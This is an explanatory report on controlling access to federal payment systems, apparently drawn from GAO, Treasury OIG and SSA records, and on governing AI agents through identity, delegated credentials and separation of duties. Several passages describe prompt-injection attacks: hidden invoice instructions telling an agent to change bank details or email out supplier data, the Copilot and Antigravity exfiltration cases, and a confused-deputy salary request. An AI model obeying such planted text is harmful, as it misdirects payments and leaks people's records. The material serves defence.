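On January 31 the bureau gave B access to the Payment Automation Manager and the Secure Payment System, and on February 3 it added the Central Accounting Reporting System. B was supposed to have permission to view, copy and print data but not change it. However, the requester had amended the request for the Secure Payment System several times, and comments in the ticket switched between "read-only" and "read/write". The last entry before approval was "read/write", and the administrator granted that access. Until officials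 corrected the mistake on February 1, B's account could create, modify and delete payment data, including payment amounts.

There is good evidence that B did not use this access. GAO reviewed the account's logs and found no sign that B had changed any data. Officials also said that B could not log in until February 5, when they gave B the credentials and guided B through the system. By then the account had been read-only for four days. The officials did not believe B knew about the mistake, but GAO could not confirm this because B did not reply to its questions either.

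The delay in handing over the credentials was lucky, and an agency should not count on a similar delay with an agent, which often receives its permissions and its key together and can start work within seconds. If it changed one record a minute, it would make 1,440 changes in a day.

GAO attributed the mistake partly to the lack of a process to verify that the access granted matched the access approved. That seems right, but a simple comparison with the ticket would not have caught this error, because the administrator had granted exactly the access requested in its last entry. The check works only if the approver settles on one level of access and nobody can edit the record afterward.

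The case also included a leak of payment data, unrelated to the write access. Employee A asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments that the US Agency for International Development had made between January 22 and 24. The spreadsheet listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they received. Employee A forwarded it to Employee B, who emailed it on January 30 to two members of the DOGE team at the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing.

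B had neither encrypted the file nor obtained approval to share it. The file had a password, but B put the password in the same email. The bureau had set up its data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving an organisation, mainly to catch personal data sent outside the federal government. Its daily review of outgoing emails also skipped messages to other agencies. Officials found the email only when they examined the laptop after B had left. They considered the disclosure low risk because the file did not include Social Security numbers, addresses or dates of birth.

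B sent the email the day before getting access to the Secure Payment System. The data came from the Payment Information Repository, which is not on the bureau's list of systems B could use. Tighter limits on B's account would therefore not have prevented the leak. An agent could also obtain data from a system it cannot open if a clerk pastes the data into a request or another agent passes it on.

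Some controls worked. When B tried to connect a removable storage device to the laptop, the laptop blocked it. The bureau also removed B's access to the payment systems on February 6, the day B resigned. But nobody held an exit interview or had B sign the usual documents about protecting data after leaving. The bureau considered these steps the Treasury's job, and the Treasury agreed but had not done them.

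### Why two audits reached different verdicts

GAO selected 15 controls from NIST's catalogue and dropped one, on alternate work sites, because it could not tell whether that control applied. Of the remaining 14, the bureau had fully implemented five, partially implemented seven and not implemented one. GAO found that the fourteenth was not applicable because the DOGE team had made no changes to the systems. The bureau did worst on system access, where it had fully implemented none of the five controls. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau agreed with three.

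| Recommendation by GAO | The bureau's reply |
|---|---|
| Define the minimum screening for broad access to payment data | Took no position; the Treasury's security manual already sets screening requirements |
| Require security and privacy training before broad access | Agreed; will require training before any access to its systems or data |
| Verify that users have signed the rules of behavior before broad access | Took no position; it already does this for its own staff, and the Treasury now does it too |
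| Verify that the access granted matches the access approved | Agreed; will add this check to its procedures |
| Hold exit interviews and get signatures even when someone leaves suddenly, and do so now for employee B | Took no position; its exit procedures do not apply to Treasury employees |
| Block unencrypted payment data sent outside the agency, or review emails to other agencies | Agreed; will add controls on sensitive data in outgoing email |

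GAO kept the three recommendations on which the bureau took no position. It replied that the Treasury sets screening levels for positions but not for systems, that GAO had seen no documents showing the new process for signing the rules, and that the bureau's written exit procedures make no exception for Treasury staff. GAO's recommendations page lists all six recommendations as open.

In June 2026, Treasury OIG called the bureau's access controls "generally adequate" and found that staff had followed the procedures for 19 of 20 users. This is consistent with GAO's findings because the two audits differed in scope. Treasury OIG examined users whose access the bureau had granted or removed between October 2024 and February 2025, across the Secure Payment System, the Payment Automation Manager and ITS.gov. Most of them appear to have gone through the normal process. GAO examined in detail the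 one DOGE team member with direct access, whom the bureau had handled outside that process. Judging by the dates and events, the exception among the 20 was employee B.

The criteria also differed. Treasury OIG tested seven NIST controls on granting and restricting access, while GAO also covered exit interviews, removable storage and data leaving by email. GAO's scale was also strict, because it could rate a control as only partially implemented if the written policy was incomplete, even if no one had broken the policy.

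The two auditors differed most clearly over the mistaken write access, though they agreed on the facts. Treasury OIG did not count it as a finding, because the bureau corrected the error within a day and the employee never used the access. GAO counted it because the bureau had no process to prevent the error from happening again. GAO's approach is better for agents, since an agent might well have used the access.

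On other points they agreed more than their headlines suggest. Treasury OIG also reported the unsigned rules and the leaked spreadsheet as findings, and added that the bureau's email policy did not make clear when names and payment amounts needed encryption and approval. It found that the bureau had no written procedure for changing users' access to the Payment Automation Manager's database, though an official said staff generally understood what to do. The bureau has since moved the database to another platform and written a procedure. Unwritten knowledge is a poor basis for handling an agent, because staff gained it from dealing with people.

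A result of 19 out of 20 also provides only limited reassurance. Even if the sample had been random, one failure in 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about one in five. The count also gives every user equal weight, although B could view data in the system that processes most federal payments.

The first AI agents in payment offices may well be brought in as B was, for an urgent project with senior backing and outside the usual onboarding. If so, GAO's close study of one exceptional user is a better guide to the risk than Treasury OIG's sample of mostly routine users.

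### Incomplete forms and late removals

There were also problems with granting and removing access for ordinary users. The head of an agency uses forms to appoint data entry operators, certifying officers and the officials who designate them, and the bureau checks and validates these forms. Treasury OIG found that 31 of 66 forms (47 percent) were incomplete when bureau staff validated them. Some lacked the appointee's signature, the date the appointee completed training, or the date the appointment took effect.

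When an agency left the effective date blank, the appointment began on the day bureau staff validated the form, so the bureau, not the agency, decided when someone gained authority over payments. The 47 percent figure is not an estimate for all forms, because the forms Treasury OIG reviewed were not a statistical sample.

The bureau responded by adding two levels of supervisory review. This may help, but supervisors can overlook a blank field just as the first reviewer did. An online form that rejects blank required fields would catch every one at little cost, and an agency could use the same kind of form to register agents.

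Treasury OIG's *Management Letter for the Deficiencies in Internal Control over Cash Management Systems* (2026) contains the results of an audit by the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG found that four users of the Secure Payment System kept their access past the bureau's limit of two business days after leaving. Managers had not held the responsible staff to the deadline or monitored whether they met it. KPMG warned that a former employee, or anyone who knew that person's login details, could use such an account to interfere with payment data. It did not report how many users had left that year, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

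This is consistent with the 19 of 20 figure. For the Secure Payment System, Treasury OIG sampled four users of the server and database, while the late removals were in the application agencies use to prepare payments. A person can have accounts at several levels of the same system, and removing one does not remove the others.

The year before, KPMG had found late removals of access on the Payment Automation Manager's mainframe and a weakness in the periodic reviews of that system's most powerful users. The bureau had fixed both problems by 2025, but late removals then turned up in the Secure Payment System. This suggests that fixing late removals one system at a time is not enough.

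Another finding, from 2019, involved three default accounts on the bureau's servers. Default accounts come with the software and aren't assigned to a particular person. The bureau reported correcting the wider problem in March 2025, but Treasury OIG's management letter lists it as partly open until auditors can confirm the fix. An agent's service account could also end up without an owner if the project that created it closed and nobody deleted the account.

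### An identity and an owner for every agent

An agent needs its own identity, separate from any employee's. People often give agents their personal or work logins, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on public comments about agent identity. If employee B had run an agent under B's own login, the bureau might have had to search the laptop to find out whether B or the agent had opened a record.

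NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. It also warns that agents installed on an employee's computer under the employee's local account are hard to include in a central register.

Each agent also needs a named human owner. Since an agency cannot discipline an agent, the owner should sign the rules of behavior for it. Before the agent gets access, the owner should confirm that the agency has tested it, much as a new employee should finish training first. A 60-day grace period makes even less sense for an agent than for an employee, because an agent could process a year's worth of invoices in that time.

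In the screening dispute, GAO objected that the Treasury set screening levels for positions and not for the systems people would use. A similar problem could arise with AI agents if an agency approves a product for general office use and assumes that the approval also covers the payment system. The agency should decide what testing each system requires, and should not give an agent access until it has passed.

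If an agent's owner leaves, the agency should suspend the agent until another employee accepts responsibility for it. If employee B had set up five agents with their own service accounts, removing B's account on February 6 would not have stopped them. The agency should also settle in advance which organisation is responsible for each agent. The bureau and the Treasury failed to arrange an exit interview even though they are parts of the same department, and an agent might involve a software vendor, the agency that bought it, and the bureau whose system it uses.

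The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a trusted registry that links each agent's identity to its authorised role. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and systems should refuse any unlisted agent or key. A payment agent's entry should also include its owner, its task, the systems involved, its level of access and an end date.

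The comparison with running agents could be difficult because it requires knowing which agents are running. Auditors told the bureau in 2020 that its inventory of certain server components needed improvement, and Treasury OIG's management letter still lists that finding as open. Refusing unlisted agents is a useful backup because it works even if nobody knows an agent exists.

### Delegated credentials

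An agent that helps a clerk needs some of the clerk's authority. A delegated credential provides it without giving the agent the clerk's password. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking agents to specific users in this way so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do. The standards it considers include OAuth, which many websites already use to let one service act for a user on another.

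Suppose a clerk asks an agent whether the government has paid the roofing company's invoice. The process could work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in, and the agent proves its own identity separately.
2. An authorization server checks what the clerk may do and what the agent may do.
3. The server issues a token, a small piece of signed data that works as a temporary pass. The token names both the clerk and the agent, allows them to read one agency's invoices, and expires after ten minutes.
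4. The agent presents the token with each request, and the invoice system checks it before answering.

If a hidden instruction in the invoice directs the agent to change the company's bank details, the system blocks the change, even if the clerk has permission to make it, because the token allows only reading. The agent should be able to take an action only if the clerk may take it, the agent is registered to take it, and the task requires it.

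This rule also prevents what security specialists call a confused deputy, where someone with little access persuades a more powerful agent to do something they could not do themselves. For example, a temporary worker who cannot see salaries might ask a payroll agent for the director's salary. The agent may answer if it uses its own broad access, but a delegated credential limits it to what the worker can see.

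When an agent works overnight, no clerk is logged in to delegate authority to it. Booth and colleagues suggest SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, as one way to identify such agents. SPIFFE identifies the program, but no employee has requested the particular action, so an overnight agent should have narrower permissions.

Agents can also request data from other agents, which may recreate the "over the shoulder" problem in software. If one agent requests payment records from a second, and the second fetches them with its own access, the payment system records only the second agent. NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry the original authorization along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. The payment system could then identify who started the request. The tokens would not have identified employee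 A, who looked at a colleague's screen, because that would require staff to record who was watching.

Credentials should also be short-lived. Developers often give an agent a permanent API key, a kind of password for software, because it is the quickest way to get the agent working. But anyone who finds the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can also use it, but only until it expires. NIST recommends tokens that work only if the sender proves it holds a matching secret key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

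Delegated credentials limit how much damage the agent can do and help show who was involved, but they do not ensure that it makes good decisions. A fraudulent letter can still mislead the agent into a harmful change that its token permits, so these credentials do not replace approval of individual actions.

The NIST work is also at an early stage. In their draft, Booth and colleagues ask questions and set no requirements. One question is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They list office work, security and software development as possible uses, but not payments. The initial project would also exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, which might leave out an agent that a university uses to draw down its federal grants.

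*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk about the planned demonstration project, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The project page at NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It offers a summary of the comments and invites more. An agency connecting an agent to a payment system now can use existing standards such as OAuth, but there is no finished NIST guide to combining them for agents.

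### Setting, checking and ending an agent's access

An agent should start with read-only access, and write access should require a separate request with its own reason, approval and end date. Under this rule, an administrator who received a ticket as confusing as employee B's would grant read-only access and ask the approver what they intended. A mistake would then usually leave the agent with too little access, which its owner would soon notice, whereas too much access can go unnoticed for months because nothing stops working.

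Once an agent has access, software should compare its actual permissions with the approved ones. GAO did this by hand in its audit, comparing the request tickets with the accounts, their roles and the privileges attached to those roles. Checking the privileges is important because an account can inherit permissions from a role that the approver never looked at. The comparison requires no judgement, so an ordinary program can do it and there is no reason to use another AI agent.

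The program should run before the agent's credential becomes active, and regularly after that. It needs a structured record of the approval that lists one level of access for each system and that nobody can change without a new approval. If the agent has more access than the record allows, the program should suspend it and alert someone other than the administrator who made the grant. The bureau has promised to check that access matches approval. A prompt check is enough for most employees, but for an agent, the next day may be too late.

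Systems also need to check permissions each time the agent acts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that some systems check only at startup and then rely on the stored answer. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent. Because the agent relies on old authorization decisions, the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. If an administrator revokes an agent's access in a system that checks only at startup, the agent may keep working until someone restarts it.

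Periodic reviews are still necessary because an agent's work changes. A reviewer can compare the agent's permissions with what it has done and remove the ones it has not used. This is easier than with employees, whose rarely used permissions may be for emergencies that only they can handle. The reviewer should be careful with seasonal tasks, because an agent that prepares year-end tax forms will look inactive in July. If its access is removed, a new approval can restore it in December.

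An agent's access should end when its task ends. The bureau's limit of two business days is reasonable for a person who has returned their laptop and left, but an agent can keep working during that time, including over a weekend. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard that can automatically create, update and revoke identities across several systems. Closing a task could then remove the agent's access to all of them without an administrator having to remember each account.

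Short-lived credentials provide a second safeguard, because access expires even if nobody remembers to remove it. This fails if the system renews credentials automatically, since an agent that can renew a ten-minute token forever has permanent access in practice. Before each renewal, the system should check that the task is still open, the agent's owner still works at the agency, and the agent's registry entry is still valid.

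Expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. If an agent's credential expires halfway through a payment schedule for 500 suppliers, the agency needs to know which entries the agent completed, or a restarted agent might enter some payments twice. The system should keep the unfinished schedule as a draft that nobody can certify until the agent or an employee has checked and completed it.

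## Read access and the copying of records

Removing an agent's read access does not retrieve the records it has already copied. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details, somebody can find the wrong entry and correct it, but copying those details leaves the database unchanged and may go unnoticed.

A reader can also deduce restricted information by combining answers that are harmless separately. Suppose a payroll system hides individual salaries but reports totals. An agent requests the total salary of an office's 12 employees and gets $1,020,000, then requests the total without the director and gets $860,000. The difference, $160,000, is the director's salary.

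People can read and copy records too, but more slowly. A clerk who opens one record a minute reads 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that reads ten a second gets through that many in 48 seconds, and 864,000 in 24 hours.

### Three conditions for a leak

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can access private data, it reads text that an attacker could control, and it can send information out.

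An agent that answers suppliers' emails could easily have access to private records, read content from outsiders and be able to send messages out. An instruction hidden in one supplier's invoice could then get it to email out other suppliers' bank details. The language model receives the official's request, the invoice and the bank details as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably judge which instructions matter based on who wrote them, as Willison explains in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025).

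Removing any one condition blocks this theft. If the agent has no access to the supplier file, it may obey the hidden line but has no bank details to steal. If it never reads text from outsiders, the attacker cannot give it the instruction. If it cannot send anything out, the bank details reach only the official's screen. Phoenix, in *The Lethal Trifecta*, therefore calls any two of the conditions survivable. That holds for this kind of theft, but not for false answers or stolen keys.

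The conditions that allow data theft through an agent are hard to remove in a payment office. Outsiders write much of the text in its internal records, including company names and the notes on invoices. Data can also leave by less obvious routes than email. For example, an agent that drafts payments could put stolen data in the reference line that the payee sees on a bank statement.

One solution is to divide the work between two agents. The first reads the invoice, has no access to other records, and extracts only the invoice number, date and amount. An ordinary program checks that each is in the expected format, and the second agent uses them to search the agency's records without seeing the invoice. However, the second agent also misses legitimate information, such as a note that the supplier has already received half the money.

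Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's email and documents, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. The security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could exploit it by emailing instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and put confidential text into a web address that the employee's software loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customer who had been affected. Customers had nothing to install, but an agency using such an assistant depends on the vendor to find and close these routes.

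### The dispute over Social Security records

A dispute at the Social Security Administration involved broad read access for people rather than AI agents. In early 2025, DOGE staff asked for access to the agency's systems, including information that identified individuals. Career officials resigned, and a new acting commissioner granted the access, according to court opinions excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026). Three organisations representing seven million people sued, arguing that giving DOGE the data was unlawful whether or not anyone misused it.

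District Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order on March 20, 2025, and a preliminary injunction on April 17. The injunction limited DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration to anonymised data and required them to have training and vetting, MeriTalk reported. Hollander objected to "how they want to do the work" rather than to the work itself, according to WBHM's *Judge orders new limits on DOGE data access at Social Security Administration*. An appeals court left the injunction in place on April 30. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had broader access than all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on June 6.

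In April 2026 the appeals court voted nine to six to vacate the injunction. The majority accepted that the plaintiffs had alleged a real injury, and compared unauthorised access to personal records with going through someone's wallet, which is an intrusion even if nothing is taken. But it held that money damages or a later permanent order might remedy the harm, so the plaintiffs did not qualify for emergency relief. The court did not decide whether the access was lawful. By the same reasoning, people might be able to sue an agency whose AI agent read their records without authority, even if nothing leaked.

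The case is still open. In *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. Government lawyers replied in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because SSA no longer had a DOGE team, and that the complaint was about granting access, not misusing data. On June 26, Hollander refused in *Order* (2026) to withdraw or suspend the earlier order.

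### What SSA admitted

On January 16, 2026, the government corrected several statements it had made to the court. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent the appeals court the full notice, which contains these admissions:

- On March 24, 2025, four days after the restraining order, a DOGE team member searched for personal information in SSA's copy of the Numident. This database holds what people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including their birth details, citizenship and parents' names.
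- On March 3, a team member had emailed the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. SSA believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but could not open it to check. It did not know whether the two had received the password.
- From March 7 to 17, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for storing its data. SSA could not determine what they had shared or whether it was still there.
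- One team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted help analysing state voter rolls. SSA had seen no evidence that the group received its data.

SSA also admitted granting two team members new access after the restraining order. One never used it, and SSA did not know whether the other had viewed personal information. The agency said it had believed its earlier statements were true when it made them.

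Bisignano (2026), SSA's commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency had since searched electronic records, reviewed a year of emails and examined hardware, and had found no evidence that the political group had received data. He added that SSA had replaced the officials involved and appointed a chief risk officer and a head of security. These steps address the voter agreement but do not establish what data went to Cloudflare.

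### What whistleblowers alleged

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then SSA's chief data officer, separately alleged that officials who had come from DOGE had copied the live Numident to a cloud environment that they administered themselves (Government Accountability Project, *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges*, 2025). He said the environment lacked independent security controls and any independent record of who used the data. He based these allegations on internal documents and on what colleagues had told him.

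In a June 2025 risk assessment described in the disclosure, career staff warned that unauthorised access to the Numident would be "catastrophic", and that developers with administrative control could open the system to the public. They recommended using no live data, involving the division that normally ran the agency's cloud systems, and obtaining a formal security authorisation first. An official approved the copying on June 25. In July the chief information officer accepted the risk, writing that the business need outweighed it.

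SSA rejected the allegation. Bisignano (2025) told the Senate that SSA's acting security chief had judged it unfounded because the location was a secured server in the agency's own cloud that had long held this data and that the agency monitored continuously. MeriTalk reported that Bisignano also wrote that nobody had accessed or shared Numident data "in any unauthorized fashion".

The two accounts overlap, because a server can be inside the agency's cloud, closed to the internet, and still be run by the people whose use of it needs checking. An independent audit of the server's administrators and logs could settle whether that is the case here. The commissioner's broader assurance looks weaker since SSA admitted the March 24 search, though the agency might argue that the search was authorised because it had not yet removed the user's access.

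*What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026), a newsletter from American Oversight, which is suing to obtain SSA's records, says the January notice "seemingly confirmed" Borges's allegations. This goes too far, since the notice does not mention the cloud copy.

In 2026, a second, anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told co-workers he had the Numident and a database of deaths, with at least one of the two databases on a thumb drive. In a statement quoted by the Office of Rep. Larson, SSA said that it, the engineer and his new employer had all strongly denied the allegation. Newsday reported that SSA's inspector general opened an investigation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the inspector general also gave the complaint to GAO.

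Neither office appears to have published findings on these allegations. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers DOGE's access at six other agencies. Four of them reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but GAO could not determine the extent of that access because the agencies did not supply enough information. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. An agency that deploys an AI agent should therefore store the record of what the agent reads where auditors can get it without its operators' help.

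### The case for sharing data to find fraud

The government has a serious argument for giving fraud investigators more data, because an agency that sees only its own records may not know that a payee has died, gone to prison or started receiving the same benefit from another program. The executive order that created DOGE directed agencies to give it full and prompt access to unclassified records, and SSA told the court that its DOGE team was looking for fraud, waste and abuse.

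Independent evidence indicates that poor matching costs money. SSA receives information from prisons, the tax service and others under more than 3,400 agreements. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs* (2026), outdated matching rules have left millions of these outside records unverified, which limits the agency's ability to prevent improper payments. But the inspector general's remedy is better matching rules for data that SSA already exchanges, which supports comparing more records but not giving a team of analysts the whole database.

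One agency can check its records against another's while seeing very little of the other's data. It could send a name, birth date and Social Security number and receive only "match" or "no match". However, this works only when investigators already know what to ask. If 40 people with different names claim benefits through one bank account, each claim may look normal, and the pattern appears only when someone examines many claims together. Finding such patterns is the best reason for broad read access, and AI agents would probably be good at it.

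Broad access does not guarantee good results. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, Hager (2025) reports that SSA officials said the DOGE team did not seem to know how to look for fraud. Those officials had been in conflict with the team, so their judgement may be biased. Still, an AI agent that does not understand the records could make the same mistakes much faster.

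The main objection to combining records is that officials can use the resulting database for purposes other than the one that justified it. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), a ruling on a database of citizens' records assembled by several agencies, federal judge Sooknanan notes that Congress set up protections against such centralisation decades ago. Later in the dispute, the Supreme Court allowed the government to reinstate an upgraded citizenship database before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

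SSA's voter agreement is a smaller example. The team had access so that it could find benefit fraud, and a political group asked the team for help with voter rolls. A reasonable compromise is to share matching results widely but allow open-ended searches only for a stated investigation and under the controls described next.

### Controls on reading and copying

Little published work seems to measure how much these controls reduce an agent's usefulness, so the reductions described here are inferences from how each control works.

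Masking hides part of a record, for example by showing only the last four digits of a bank account. A better method for fraud work replaces each account number with a code that is the same wherever the number appears. An agent can then find 40 claims that share an account without seeing the number, and an investigator can look up the number if the pattern seems suspicious. But the agent will not detect that two account numbers differ by one mistyped digit, because their codes look unrelated. Masking gives limited protection if the record still shows a birth date and address, which may be enough to identify someone.

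Access to one record at a time suits an agent that answers questions. When a roofing company calls about its invoice, the system opens only that company's file to the agent, so a hidden instruction to fetch other suppliers' details fails. The same restriction would make a fraud-checking agent nearly useless, because it could not compare claims.

Query limits let an agent compare some records while restricting how many it can copy. With a limit of 500 records a day, a misled agent exposes at most 500 people a day. If an office runs 50 agents with separate limits, they could expose 25,000, so the system should also count the total number of records they read. Limits can interfere with legitimate work at busy times, such as when an agent preparing year-end tax forms needs every employee's record. The agency could raise the limit for that task and lower it again afterward.

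Limits on the number of records do not protect totals. Many systems refuse totals for very small groups, but a ten-person minimum would have allowed both questions about the director's office. The system would have to refuse totals for groups that differ by only one or two people, or add small random errors to its answers. Random errors are tolerable in a study of average pay but not in a payroll reconciliation, which has to balance to the cent.

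For open-ended searches, the agent can examine many records in an isolated workspace that has no internet connection and releases only checked results. Setting one up takes time, and the model has to run inside it, which may rule out the newest commercial models. According to SSA's risk assessment, someone other than the workspace's users must administer it, or the users can connect it to the outside themselves. Developers who are only testing software should use invented records, though these may lack the unusual cases that cause real systems to fail.

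Outbound filtering addresses the third of Willison's conditions. SSA's insider-threat staff watch for emails with large attachments, documents containing words such as "sensitive", and large uploads to websites. These checks can catch careless copying, but they may miss a list of 1,000 names because the file is small, and they cannot read encrypted files. SSA also enforces encryption on USB drives, which protects the data if a drive is lost but does not stop a departing employee who knows the password from taking it.

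Limiting agents to a short list of permitted destinations is probably more effective than scanning what they send. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* summarises a 2025 demonstration in which hidden text on a web page induced Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect passwords and code and send them out by opening a malicious website in its browser. A tool limited to approved sites could not have done this unless one of those sites passed data on. The restriction also prevents an agent from checking a new supplier's website, so an employee would have to do that.

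Some work requires an export, such as sending a list of payees to another agency. A person should approve any export above a set size, after seeing which fields it includes, who will receive it, why the recipient needs it and when the recipient will delete it. This review delays urgent requests, and a hurried approver may not read them. The official who authorised the Numident copy replied with little more than the word "Approved", according to Borges's disclosure.

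The export software should block the file until it has the approval, because a written procedure alone is easy to bypass. SSA had procedures for data exchange agreements, but nobody reviewed the voter agreement under them. The software should also add up the records an agent exports over time, or an agent could send 10,000 records in a hundred files of 100 without needing approval.

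## Dividing the work so that no agent controls a whole payment

An agency can limit every agent's access and still lose control of its payments, because several agents with small permissions can complete a payment together. Suppose one agent adds suppliers, another drafts payment schedules, and a third works inside the certifying officer's login. No single agent can make a payment, but anyone who can direct all three can pay whomever they choose. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory for this problem decades ago, mainly with human users in mind, so it needs some adjustment for agents that can give each other work.

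### Two keys and approved programs

Separation of duties entered the computer security literature through *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. Different people or different programs could hold the keys, so the principle covered software from the start. Those three failures also match the usual problems with agents. An agent's mistake is an accident, prompt injection is a deception, and using a stolen key abuses the trust that the system places in its owner.

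The paper's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants access, and therefore the "unit of accountability". An employee's account and an agent's service account are both principals. If two agents log in with the same account, the system treats them as one principal, even if the agency gives them different names.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned separation of duties into rules for business records. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarises them. Users may change important data only through approved programs, each user needs explicit permission for each program, and only a security officer may change those permissions. Somebody must also certify that each program leaves the data in a valid state, which is separate from certifying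 a payment. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, the program must post both sides of an entry or neither. An agent that can only call a "save draft schedule" function follows these rules, but direct write access to the payment database would break them.

Clark and Wilson also needed separation of duties because a program can check that the books balance but not that anyone repaired the roof. Computers, they wrote, "do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world". Businesses therefore have one person order the work, another confirm that it was done, and a third pay for it, so that each person's knowledge helps ensure the records match what happened. This need for independent knowledge is easy to overlook when agents do the work. If two agents with separate permissions both rely on the roofing company's invoice, the agency has only the company's word that the roof was repaired.

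### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, one person may not hold both the drafting and certifying roles, so an employee who certifies schedules can never draft one. Under dynamic separation, an employee may hold both roles but may not use both on the same payment. She can draft the roofer's payment and certify the payroll, but somebody else has to certify the roofer's payment.

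Static separation is easier to enforce because an administrator can check it by looking at who has which role. According to *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009), a system can check dynamic separation only while running, and must check the user's identity as well as the role. It therefore needs a record of who has done what to each payment.

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where staff often have good reasons to act in both roles. This objection is weaker for agents. A small office that cannot easily find another clerk can set up another agent in an afternoon, so it has little reason to let one agent hold two conflicting roles. It may still run out of independent employees to own the agents.

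The US standard for role-based access defines dynamic separation as a rule that no user may activate two conflicting roles in the same session, the period between logging in and logging out. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, point out that a user can draft a payment, log out, log in again and certify it without breaking this rule. The rule therefore offers almost no protection against an agent that starts a new session for every task.

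Static separation can also fail when a user's permissions change. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user named Bob places an order and then loses the permission to order goods. An administrator later gives him permission to authorise payments, and he pays for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once.

Bob's case matters more for agents because of the short-lived credentials recommended earlier. At 10:00, an agent might receive a ten-minute token to draft a schedule, and at 10:15 another to submit a certification. Each token satisfies least privilege, and a check of current permissions would show no conflict. The system has to record that this agent drafted this payment. It should also record who owns the agent, because a replacement with the same owner and instructions will have a new identity and no recorded history.

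Li and colleagues also distinguish the goal of separation from the usual means of achieving it, a rule that nobody may hold two named roles. If an administrator gives the drafting role permission to certify, everyone who drafts can also certify, but the system reports no violation because nobody holds both the drafting and the certifying role. An agency should therefore check what each role permits rather than rely on its name.

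### A formal rule that includes delegation

Li and colleagues define the goal as ensuring that, when a task should require at least *k* users, no *k* − 1 users together hold all the permissions it needs. With the usual minimum of two users, no single user may hold them all.

Their rule counts the permissions that users hold themselves. For agents it also has to count permissions that a principal can reach through others. For a given payment, let:

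- *T* be the set of permissions needed to complete it
- *P(u)* be the permissions that principal *u* holds
- *R(u)* be *u* together with every principal that *u* can direct, including through intermediaries
- *E(u)* be all the permissions held by the principals in *R(u)*

The duties are separated only if, for every principal *u*, *E(u)* does not contain the whole of *T*.

Dividing the work requires deciding when one principal directs another. A clerk who sends a schedule to a certifying officer does not direct the officer, who can refuse it and is personally liable for it. An agent that carries out whatever another agent asks is under that agent's direction. It is less clear whether an approving agent is under direction when it is told to think critically but reads free text from the proposing agent. That text can contain persuasion or hidden commands, so a cautious agency would count it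 as direction. The case is different if the approving agent receives only fields that an ordinary program has checked, such as the amount.

The table applies the rule to four duties. Because US law does not allow an agent to certify payments, the certification agent in the example works inside the certifying officer's login.

| Principal | Duty it holds | Whom it can direct | Duties within its reach |
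|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Create payee | Nobody | Create payee |
| Drafting agent | Draft schedule | Supplier agent | Create payee, draft schedule |
| Certification agent | Certify | Nobody | Certify |
| Reconciliation agent | Reconcile | Nobody | Reconcile |
| Coordinating agent | None | All four agents | All four duties |

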